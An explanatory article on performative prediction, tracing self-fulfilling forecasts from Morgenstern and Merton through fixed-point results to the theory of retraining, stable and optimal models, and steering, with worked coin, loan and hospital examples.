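# Performative Prediction and Self-Fulfilling Forecasts

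## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. In the standard example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, meaning failure to repay, and charges a higher interest rate to cover that risk. The higher rate makes the repayments harder to meet, so the applicant is more likely to default than he would be at the ordinary rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) used this case to introduce the idea to machine learning, where the phrase is now also the name of a mathematical framework. How strong the effect is in real loans is an empirical question.

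The outcome is what actually happens, such as a borrower repaying or defaulting. The prediction, or forecast, is a statement about the outcome made beforehand, often a probability. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. A bank that forecasts a 20% chance of default has a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if he defaults. A score is the loss with its sign reversed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in their survey *Performative Prediction* that the usual theory of machine learning cannot account for the bank's effect on its borrower, because it treats the process that generates the data as fixed whatever the model predicts.

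A forecast is self-fulfilling when it makes the outcome it predicts more likely, as the bank's forecast does, and self-negating when it makes that outcome less likely. Traffic forecasts are the usual example of the self-negating kind. A navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and it fills up.

Neither word implies that the forecast ends up exactly right or exactly wrong. Suppose a borrower would have a 10% chance of defaulting at the bank's lowest interest rate, and every ten percentage points in the bank's forecast add five points to that chance because the bank charges a higher rate. A forecast of 40% then produces a true probability of 30%. The forecast was self-fulfilling because it tripled the probability of default, but it was still too high.

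### Four routes of influence

A forecast can change an outcome only if someone acts on it. Often the public does, as when drivers take a road that the map shows as clear, or depositors withdraw their money after hearing that their bank is in trouble. A forecast can affect outcomes in this way only if it is made public.

The borrower, on the other hand, may never learn what the bank predicted about him. The forecast affects him because the bank has power over him and acts on it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes a similar process in schools. A teacher believes that a pupil has great ability, therefore teaches the pupil better or shows more warmth, and the pupil goes on to do well. To test whether the belief had an influence, Biggs asks whether the pupil would have done worse if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre. If not, the belief only reflected the pupil's ability.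 Psychologists have tried to run this test by telling teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential, and then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. But teachers may see through the deception. Biggs suspects that they did so in later replications, after the press had reported the first results, and he therefore treats experiments on belief as giving a lower bound on its effect.

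A forecast can also determine which outcomes people observe. A police force that patrols the streets with the highest predicted crime will observe more of the crime on those streets, even if the amount of crime there has not changed. A bank that rejects every applicant above a certain predicted risk never finds out which of them would have repaid.

Finally, the forecaster may act on the outcome itself. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Whether a loan fits this case depends on who makes the forecast. A credit bureau that sells its ratings to lenders only predicts, whereas a lender with its own model also sets the interest rate. A forecaster in the lender's position can lower its prediction error by influencing the outcome directly, without having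 to persuade anybody.

### The outcome and the record

Forecasters seldom observe outcomes directly. They see records, such as arrests instead of crimes, or reported defaults instead of all the debts people failed to pay. A forecast may change the outcome, the record, or both, and not necessarily in the same direction.

Suppose two streets each have 100 thefts a year. A forecast rates the first as dangerous, so the police patrol it. Patrols may deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues note, so suppose thefts there fall to 80. If officers record 60% of thefts on a street they patrol and 30% on a street they don't, the record will show 48 thefts on the patrolled street and 30 on the other. The forecast was self-negating for the outcome, because it led to fewer thefts on the patrolled street, but self-fulfilling for the record, which shows more thefts there. Anyone who calculates the forecast's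 loss from the record will conclude that the forecast was good.

Biggs makes the same distinction in his definition. A prophecy fulfils itself only if the pupil actually becomes able. If the teacher merely sees ability that is not there, Biggs calls it confirmation bias. The two processes call for different remedies, because a second examiner would expose the teacher's mistake but would only confirm a real change in the pupil.

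### Morgenstern and Merton

Economists worried about this problem long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, discussed it in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"). The first English extracts appeared only in 2012, as *Excerpts from 'Wirtschaftsprognose'*. Many of his contemporaries hoped to forecast the economy with the new statistical methods of the 1920s. Morgenstern thought they would fail because an authoritative forecast that reaches many people causes economic activity, which changes the outcome it predicted. Forecasting a natural event does not change the event in this way.

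If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public will react to the adjusted forecast too. The forecaster would then have to allow for that reaction, and so on. Morgenstern illustrated this kind of regress with Sherlock Holmes, who is trying to escape Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. Moriarty can work this out as well, which gives Holmes a reason to go on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends.

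Besides the problem of publicity, he thought economic data were too mixed and samples too small for statistical induction, according to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog post on his argument. Solving the regress would therefore not have been enough to change his mind.

Morgenstern mainly feared that publishing a true forecast would make it false. Twenty years later the American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case and gave it the name it still has. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton defines the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new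 behaviour, which makes the definition come true. He remarks that astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit, but rumours about a bank become part of the bank's situation.

Merton worried less about the bank's failure than about the lesson people draw afterwards. The prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right, which can sustain the error and produce what Merton called a "reign of error". He applied the idea mainly to race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were natural strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that strikes opened up, and the unionists counted this as confirmation. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun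 to admit Black workers. This is the right kind of comparison, though those industries may have differed in other ways.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is too narrow for performative prediction because it requires the initial belief to be false. Biggs relaxes this to "false or arbitrary", because there is sometimes no prior fact for the belief to match. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable to begin with. But Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what caused what. British drivers who keep left because they expect others to do so do not meet his definition, since they know why everybody does it. The wider sense used for predictive models requires neither falsehood nor misunderstanding. A bank may know exactly how its interest rates affect its borrowers, and its forecasts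 will still influence defaults. Merton called the self-negating case the "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside in a footnote.

### When a public forecast can still come true

In 1954 two papers gave Morgenstern a formal answer. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which have no effect because the forecaster keeps them to himself, from public ones, which can change events. They asked when a public prediction can be correct despite the change it causes. Their example was a commodity price forecast, which affects the price because suppliers act on the price they expect. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which might shift voters towards the party leading in the polls (the bandwagon effect) or the one trailing (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting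 Intentions*, note that researchers still disagree about how strong either effect is, but Simon's argument applies to both.

Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, such as a vote share or a probability, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p. The published forecast is correct, with its own effect included, when R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome does not jump suddenly as p changes.

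When the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, the proof can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because the forecast there is 0 and no outcome can be lower. It ends on or below the diagonal at the right edge, because the forecast there is 1 and no outcome can be higher. If the curve starts or ends on the diagonal, then 0 or 1 is a correct public forecast. Otherwise the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it, and if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is correct. In calculus this is the intermediate value theorem. For forecasts of many quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed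 point theorem, a result in topology.

The earlier borrower example shows how this answers Morgenstern. There R(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, and the line meets the diagonal at 20%, so if the bank forecasts 20%, the rate it charges makes that forecast correct. If an analyst starts at 10% and keeps allowing for the reaction, a forecast of 10% leads to a true probability of 15%, a forecast of 15% to 17.5%, and a forecast of 17.5% to 18.75%. The corrections never end, but the forecasts approach 20%. With a steeper curve they can move away from the crossing instead, though the crossing still exists. Self-negating forecasts, which Morgenstern found so threatening, are in one respect the easy case. If a higher forecast always leads to a lower outcome, the response curve falls from left to right and can meet the rising diagonal only once, so there is exactly one correct forecast.

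### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster might never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. If suppliers only half believe it, the price will differ from what it would be if they fully believed it, so the correct forecast to publish will differ too.

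In his own model, Palacio-Vera drops the assumption that the forecaster knows this. He distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers looking for an empty road, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If hermits make up a significant part of the public, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster cannot tell how many people believe him. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that everyone believes can be correct because people believe it, even though no correct private forecast was possible.

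Continuity is also a real restriction. Suppose a road will almost certainly jam if the published chance of a jam is below 50%, because everyone then drives there, and will almost certainly stay clear otherwise. The response curve jumps over the diagonal, so no single number is correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

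Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles the jump by changing what counts as correct. He lets the forecaster choose at random between forecasting rules, and requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, including within groups of similar cases. On the awkward road, the forecaster could publish 49% on half the days and 51% on the other half, in random order. Jams then occur on about half of all days, and the average forecast is 50%. Separating the 49% days from the 51% days would reveal the error, but a test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike would not detect it. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find such rules efficiently if outcomes stay within a bounded range, without assuming continuity. The guarantee applies to the forecasts on average, not to each one.

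When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast may be correct. Take a firm that has to renew its loans every year. If the published forecast of its default risk is 30% or less, lenders renew and the true risk is 10%. If the forecast is 60% or more, they refuse and the true risk is 80%. Between those levels, the true risk climbs steadily as more lenders pull out. Plotted against the forecast, the true risk is a curve with no jumps. It meets the diagonal, where forecast and true risk are equal, at 10%, 45% and 80%, so any of these three forecasts would be correct if published. The firm's books are the same in each case, so the forecaster could not work out which number to announce by studying the firm alone. Merton's bank is in the same position because "it will survive" and "it will fail" would each come true if everyone believed it.

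The theorem does not guarantee that the crossing people actually reach is a good one. For the firm and its lenders, 10% is better than 80%. The three forecasts also differ in how well they let the forecaster predict the outcome. The average squared loss of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.16 at 80% and nearly 0.25 at 45%, where even a correct forecast predicts the outcome little better than a coin toss. Perdomo proves that there are extreme cases in which a forecaster passes every test of agreement between forecasts and outcomes, but explains none of the variation in those outcomes and has a loss at least as high as that of any rival model on the data that the rival's own use would produce. The forecaster could never learn this from the incoming data, which show only what happens under the forecasts actually published.

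## Retraining and stable models

If a bank keeps the same loan-default model for several years, its forecasts usually get worse because borrowers and the economy change. The standard remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. Sometimes, though, the model itself causes part of the change. For example, people who commit fraud adapt to the software that detects it, so this year's detector changes what next year's fraud looks like. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens when a firm keeps retraining in this situation, and whether the process ever settles down.

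### The framework

The 1954 papers dealt with a single public forecast, whereas a predictive model makes a separate prediction for each person, based on facts called features, such as income or age. The model's parameters, written θ, are numbers that determine how it turns features into predictions. The model can change both the outcomes and the features. For example, one borrower defaults because the bank charged him more, while another closes a credit card because he has heard that lenders dislike open accounts.

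Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a bank might deal with the first kind of reaction by predicting default risk separately for each interest rate. They consider the second kind harder to fix because it breaks the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers.

The distribution map D describes these reactions by assigning to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of features and outcomes that arises when that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. The framework does not specify why people react as they do, but it assumes that the data distribution depends only on the current model, so a bank that used the same model in two different years would get the same distribution both times.

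The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data. To minimise the performative risk directly, a bank would have to know how borrowers would react to models it had never used.

Retraining requires much less knowledge. The bank collects data while model θ is in use, finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, and switches to it. Each round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ), the model that best fits D(θ). A model is stable if G(θ) = θ, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

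A stable model is therefore a fixed point, as a correct public forecast was for Grunberg and Modigliani. It need not be correct, because it only has to fit the data produced by its own use at least as well as the other models the bank considers. If the bank considers only straight-line formulas and the true relation between income and default is curved, a stable model will be wrong about many borrowers.

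### A coin that leans towards its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin. Each coin has a feature x, which is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The parameter θ thus measures how far the model departs from even odds. Suppose the true probability of heads is

1/2 + 0.2x + 0.25θx.

The term 0.2x is the bias the coins would have if the model forecast 50% for all of them. The term 0.25θx is the effect of the forecast, which moves the true probability a quarter of a percentage point for each point the forecast is from 50%.

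When θ = 0, coins with x = 1 land heads 70% of the time and coins with x = −1 land heads 30% of the time, so the best fit by squared error is θ = 0.20. Once that model is in use, coins with x = 1 land heads 75% of the time, because the forecast changes their probability of heads. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.25, the next round gives 0.2625, and the sequence approaches 0.267. At that value, the model forecasts heads with probability 76.7% for x = 1, which matches the actual frequency.

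The stable value solves θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, whose only solution is 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27. Each round of retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to this value. Retraining does not lead to the optimal model, which in this example has θ = 0.4.

### When retraining converges

The paper's main theorem uses three quantities to state conditions under which retraining always behaves as well as it does with the coin.

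The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If the parameters of two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The theorem measures the difference between distributions with the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is thought of as heaps of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape them into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. In the coin example, a change of 0.1 in θ moves 2.5% of the probability between tails (0) and heads (1), a distance of 1, so the sensitivity is 0.025 / 0.1 = 0.25.

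γ-strong convexity requires that, for any fixed data point, the loss curves upwards everywhere as a function of the model parameters, at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. The loss therefore has a single lowest point, so the best fit is always unique.

A loss is β-smooth if its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. This rules out losses with kinks.

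By the theorem, if ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem applies when the sensitivity ε is below 1. The coin's sensitivity is 1/4, so each round leaves at most a quarter of the distance, and in the worked example it leaves exactly a quarter.

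The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and shows that retraining brings them closer together. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so it sits at the bottom of the bowl for those data, where the slope is zero. Now keep the same parameters but switch to the data from θ. By the definition of sensitivity, the two sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Smoothness then implies that the slope at G(θ′) is no longer zero but is at most β times that difference. Because the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a point with a small slope must be close to the bottom. Dividing the slope by γ gives the greatest possible distance, so

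distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a fixed proportion. By Banach's fixed point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

This condition is much stronger than the continuity that sufficed in 1954, and it guarantees that retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Continuity alone allows several correct forecasts, as with the firm that has to renew its loans every year. In that example, the true risk rises by 70 points while the forecast rises by 30, so the sensitivity is about 2.3, well above the limit of 1 for squared error. Retraining still settles, but at 10% if it starts below 45% and at 80% if it starts above. Retraining can therefore converge when the sensitivity exceeds the limit, but convergence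 is no longer guaranteed, and the result may depend on the starting point.

### What fails without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. For each one, they construct a case in which the others hold but retraining never converges.

Retraining can fail when the data are too sensitive to the forecast. Suppose the forecast is a single number θ, the outcome always equals 1 + εθ, and the loss is squared error. If ε is 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so each round of retraining raises the forecast by one and no stable model exists. If ε is 2, a forecast of −1 is stable, but a forecaster who starts at 0 moves to 1, then 3, 7 and 15, ever further from −1. Retraining can also fail when the data jump, as on the road that jams when the published chance of a jam is below 50%. The forecast then alternates forever between a value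 near 0 and one near 1.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weakly the model influences the outcome. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome y equal εθ for some ε > 0, and let the loss be yθ. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. A positive θ produces a positive outcome, for which the best fit is −1. That model produces a negative outcome, for which the best fit is 1. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other starting point alternates between −1 and 1. In ordinary machine learning, strong convexity speeds up the search for the best model without affecting how good that model is, but here it affects whether retraining converges.

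A kink in the loss can also keep retraining from converging. In the paper's example, the best fit is at the kink, and a small change in the outcome can move the kink a long way. With a sensitivity of 0.1, a forecaster who starts at 2 goes to −5, returns to 2, and repeats this indefinitely.

Stable models exist in more cases than retraining can find them. If the parameters are confined to a bounded range and the loss is convex and continuous, at least one stable model exists at any finite sensitivity. The proof gives no method for reaching it.

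### Retraining in practice

The theorem assumes that the firm sees the whole distribution and refits its model completely each time, but real firms have only samples. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on samples still brings the model close to the stable one and keeps it there, provided the sensitivity is below half the earlier limit and the samples are large enough. However, the sample size their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a model with hundreds of them.

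Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an improved method from 2020 in which the firm draws one new data point, adjusts the model slightly, puts it into use and repeats. This converges to the stable model under the original limit on sensitivity, as long as the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and their random variation is bounded.

A firm can keep one model in use while it collects more data and refines the next version, rather than releasing a new model after each data point. This takes fewer releases but more data. Frequent releases work well when the model has little influence on the data, since the problem is then close to ordinary machine learning. When the influence is strong, less frequent releases converge faster.

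### A simulation with credit data

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining outside hand-made examples by running a simulation based on a public credit data set from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. They used the records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features each. In the simulation, a bank predicts default with logistic regression, which weights each feature and turns the total into a probability.

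The applicants then try to look safer by changing three features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Each change carries a penalty that rises with its square, and a larger sensitivity ε makes the penalty smaller. An applicant who balances this penalty against a lower predicted risk shifts each feature by ε times the weight that the bank's model puts on it. These changes do not affect whether the applicant defaults, so the simulation covers people gaming a model, not high interest rates causing defaults.

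Retraining converged within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, where the loss can be plotted as a surface, retraining stopped close to the optimal model at a small sensitivity and oscillated at a large one.

In this setting, the theorem guarantees convergence only for sensitivities below a limit of at most about 0.03. Of the sensitivities tested with full retraining, only 0.01 was below it. The experiments also included a version in which the bank adjusts its model by one small step per round instead of refitting it. None of the sensitivities in those runs met the theory's condition, but the process still converged when they were small. The theorem's limit therefore seems cautious for data like these, although no better general limit is possible.

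The simulation is weak evidence about real lending, however, because only its starting data came from real borrowers. The researchers specified how applicants would react, and they chose the kind of gradual, predictable reaction that the theorem covers. The simulation shows that retraining can settle if borrowers behave this way, but it did not test whether they do.

### Relaxing the assumptions

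Much of the later research replaces one of the original assumptions with something more realistic. For example, the original assumptions do not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues (2023) studied how to find stable neural networks, but their condition on how the data may react is more restrictive than the original one, according to *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026).

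Another assumption is that the data distribution depends only on the model in use. But a borrower whom a bank refused last year may still have a damaged credit record after the bank changes its model. In 2022, Brown and colleagues proposed a version in which the next distribution depends on both the previous distribution and the model in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining also converges in this version, under a broader definition of sensitivity that covers both influences.

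Several firms may also predict the same people's behaviour. If two banks compete for borrowers, each bank's data depend on the other's model. Narang and colleagues showed in 2023 that firms that all retrain at the same time converge to a joint stable point under suitable conditions on their losses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey other extensions, including a public that loses trust in a forecaster after inaccurate predictions, and generative models that train on their own output. For these generative models, retraining converges if the share of generated data in each new training set is small enough.

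All these results require the data to change gradually with the model, but many institutions act on thresholds. In some American school districts, counsellors give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level, so a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in a pupil's outcome. The randomised forecasting rules of Perdomo are approximately stable even with such thresholds, provided that predictions affect only the outcomes and not the features, and that each outcome is yes or no. The forecaster obtains these rules by choosing each forecast to offset the errors accumulated so far.

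### What accuracy after deployment can hide

A firm can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to the data collected under the current one. If the new model does no better on those data, the current model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because a stable model produces data that give no reason to doubt it. A model that would do better once in use can even look worse on those data, as the optimal coin model does.

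A forecaster cannot escape this echo chamber by insisting on forecasts that match what happens. Perdomo proves that if the forecasts match the outcomes they cause, on average and within suitably chosen groups, then the predictor is stable under squared error.

His example of how bad this can be has no features. An event's probability is one percentage point above the published forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so every forecast is off by only one point. A forecaster who always publishes 0% has an average squared loss of 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time. Another forecaster, who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number, matches the outcomes as closely as the forecaster in the road example did, but her average loss is about 0.25, almost the highest possible in this setting.

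Retraining would increase the first forecaster's loss. After publishing 0%, he would observe the event 1% of the time and raise his forecast to 1%. The event would then happen 2% of the time, and so on. After fifty rounds of fitting the data correctly, he would reach 50%, and from there he would alternate between 50% and 51%. This example is artificial, since few real events follow their forecasts so closely, but it shows that repeatedly correcting a forecast to match the latest outcomes can raise the loss round after round.

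Van Amsterdam and colleagues warned in the journal *Patterns* in 2025 that a medical model can remain accurate because its use harms patients. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment to two groups of 500 patients, and 20% of the first group and 40% of the second die. A model trained on these patients predicts exactly those risks. Doctors see the predictions, decide that intensive treatment is wasted on the second group, and stop giving it. That group's death rate rises from 40% to 70%, which means 150 more deaths.

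A common measure of a medical model is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, with ties counted as half. By this measure the model has improved from 62% before the change to 75% afterwards, because the two groups now differ more. Somebody who compared the forecast of 40% with the actual death rate of 70% would notice the discrepancy, but would usually respond by retraining the model, and the new model would correctly forecast 70%. It would be stable as long as the doctors went on withholding treatment. To discover the extra deaths, the hospital would have to compare these patients with similar ones whose doctors had not acted on the forecasts.

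So far, the forecaster has observed the people the model affects. Rodemann and colleagues instead consider a firm that trains on a sample and then releases its model to a larger population. For example, a company might test a route-planning app on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it several times as those drivers react, and then release it across the Bay Area. The question is how much worse the app could do there than in the test.

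Rodemann and colleagues derive upper bounds on this gap. The bounds grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions, and often with the number of times the firm retrains on their data. A model that changes its sample more therefore gives less assurance about everyone else. In the worst case the bounds allow, the San Francisco drivers follow the app, so its forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Good test results would then be misleading about the drivers elsewhere. They did not observe this happening, but a guarantee has to cover it when nobody knows how people will react.

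Based on the bounds, they advise the firm to release the model it fitted first, before the sample had reacted, because that model has the tightest guarantee. They advise using the later rounds to estimate how many people in the population will react.

They illustrate the size of the bounds with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had changed in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. Assuming that the population itself does not react, they calculate with 95% confidence that a model retrained on the changed sample has an average loss in the population at most 0.3 higher than its loss in the sample. Of this, 0.01 comes from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from the changes within it. They use the logistic loss, on which always predicting 50% scores 0.69, so a gap of 0.3 is wide even though only 3% of the sample changed. The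 records do not include any predictions that job centres made at the time, so there is no way to tell how many of the 1,816 changes a forecast caused.

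## Optimal models: lower error by learning or by steering

A model can be stable even if another model would have a lower loss once the firm used it. The optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that result from using it. If the choice of model does not affect the data, the stable and optimal models are the same. Perdomo and colleagues use their coin example to show how the two can differ when a model influences the data.

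### Why overstating pays

As before, coins with x = 1 land heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and this frequency rises by a quarter of a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. Retraining settles at 76.7%, where the forecast matches the actual frequency of heads. Coins with x = −1 are the mirror image, so we need to follow only those with x = 1.

The average squared loss for a model with parameter θ is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ². This is lowest at θ = 0.4, so the optimal model forecasts a 90% chance of heads. The coins then land heads 80% of the time.

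| Model | Forecast for x = 1 | Actual frequency of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (θ = 0.20) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable (θ = 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.40) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has a lower average loss than the stable model, even though its forecast is off by ten percentage points. If heads has probability p and the forecast is f, the average squared loss is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term measures how uncertain the coin is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The stable model's forecast equals the true probability, so its loss is the uncertainty term alone, 0.179. The optimal model's forecast error adds 0.01, but the model makes the coins more predictable, which lowers the uncertainty term to 0.16 and gives a total loss of 0.17.

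Raising the forecast one point above the stable model increases the loss on the existing coins by only 0.0001, the square of the change. The higher forecast also turns a quarter of a percent of the coins from tails to heads, and each of these lowers the loss by about 0.55, for a total reduction of about 0.0014. Exaggerating the forecast therefore lowers the loss at first. But the added error grows with the square of the distance from the stable model, and beyond 90% a further point adds more loss than it removes.

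A firm that used the optimal model and then retrained it would undo the improvement. It would find that the forecast of 90% was too high, lower it to 80%, and keep lowering it toward 76.7% with further retraining. The loss would rise from 0.170 to 0.175 after one round and approach 0.179.

When the coin is self-negating, the forecaster can lower the loss by understating the chance of heads. Suppose each percentage point of forecast above 50% reduces the frequency of heads by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is then 66%, which is correct, with a loss of 0.2244. The optimal forecast is 63.3%, although the coin lands heads 66.7% of the time, and its loss is only slightly lower, at 0.2233. With either kind of coin, the forecaster shifts the forecast in whichever direction moves the coin away from 50:50, where it is hardest to predict.

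The exaggeration becomes extreme when the forecast has a stronger influence on the outcome. As the sensitivity of the self-fulfilling coin approaches 0.3, the optimal forecast approaches 100%, while the coin lands heads about 85% of the time.

A forecaster who can influence an outcome does not always have an incentive to steer it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a large margin can dissuade people from voting. In their model, the forecast shifts the average margin but leaves its random variation unchanged. The only error in a correct forecast is then that random variation, which influence cannot reduce, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. Under squared error, a forecaster who could publish a correct forecast gains by departing from it only if doing so makes the outcome more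 predictable.

### Learning and steering

Suppose a firm currently uses model φ and is considering model θ. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that arise under φ. The performative risk of θ can then be split into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The formula holds because the added and subtracted terms cancel, and it separates two ways of reducing the loss. Learning, the only way considered in ordinary machine learning, lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss under present conditions. Steering lowers the term in brackets, the change in loss caused by the data shifting from D(φ) to D(θ).

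On the stable coin model's data, the optimal model has a loss of 0.197, which is 0.018 higher than the stable model's 0.179. Steering then lowers the optimal model's loss by 0.027 to 0.170, a net improvement of 0.009 over the stable model.

How the improvement divides between learning and steering depends on which model the firm starts from. Suppose it starts by forecasting 50% for every coin, with a loss of 0.25. Under those forecasts, the coins land heads 70% of the time, so the optimal model, which forecasts 90%, also has a loss of 0.25 on the resulting data. With this starting model, the whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.170 comes from steering.

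A firm may steer its users without intending to. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) contrasts training a model on historical data, which can lower error only by learning, with choosing a model by randomised trials after release, which can also lower it by steering. If a video platform releases two recommendation models to different groups of users and keeps the one with the lower error, it will favour a model that makes its users more predictable. Such a model could, for example, promote creators who always make the same sort of video, because their audiences are easier to forecast.

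The distinction also applies to firms with goals other than accuracy. Hardt and colleagues mention a platform that recommends addictive videos to raise viewing time. It could learn which viewers already like to watch for hours, or it could steer more viewers toward watching that long.

### How far apart the two models can be

The split gives a bound on the distance d between the parameters of a stable model and an optimal one. The stable model minimizes the loss on its own data, and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so moving to the optimal model increases the loss on that data by at least (γ/2)d². Steering reduces the loss by at most Lεd, where ε is the sensitivity from the convergence theorem and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The optimal model's overall loss is no higher than the stable model's, so the increase can't exceed the reduction,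 and d is at most 2Lε/γ.

For the self-fulfilling coin, γ is 2 and ε is 0.25. L is 1 because changing the outcome from tails to heads changes the squared loss by at most 1. The bound is therefore 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.13.

Weak influence keeps the two models close, but the bound on the distance between them can be too loose to exclude any model. Miller and colleagues prove that retraining can converge to the worst model available, even when the loss satisfies all the conditions of the convergence theorem.

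The coin can reproduce their result if it starts out fair and has a sensitivity of 0.75, which is below 1, the limit at which convergence is no longer guaranteed. If the firm forecasts 100% heads for x = 1, the coins land heads 87.5% of the time and the average loss is 0.125. Retraining lowers the forecast to 87.5%, then to 78.1%, and so on towards 50%. The loss rises to 0.180, then 0.210, and approaches 0.25. The only stable forecast, 50%, has the highest loss of any forecast in the model's range.

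In the general construction, this happens when the sensitivity is between half the theorem's limit and the full limit. Below half the limit, and under one further condition, the performative risk is convex. It is shaped like a single bowl, so a firm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. The further condition is that the data from a blend of two models must be no harder to predict, on average, than a mixture of the data from the two original models, whichever model makes the predictions.

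The result shows that this problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. An influence of three quarters of a point for every point of forecast is very strong. At a quarter of a point, the stable model of the coin is only 0.009 worse than the optimal one. For the election forecast, the performative risk is convex at any strength of influence.

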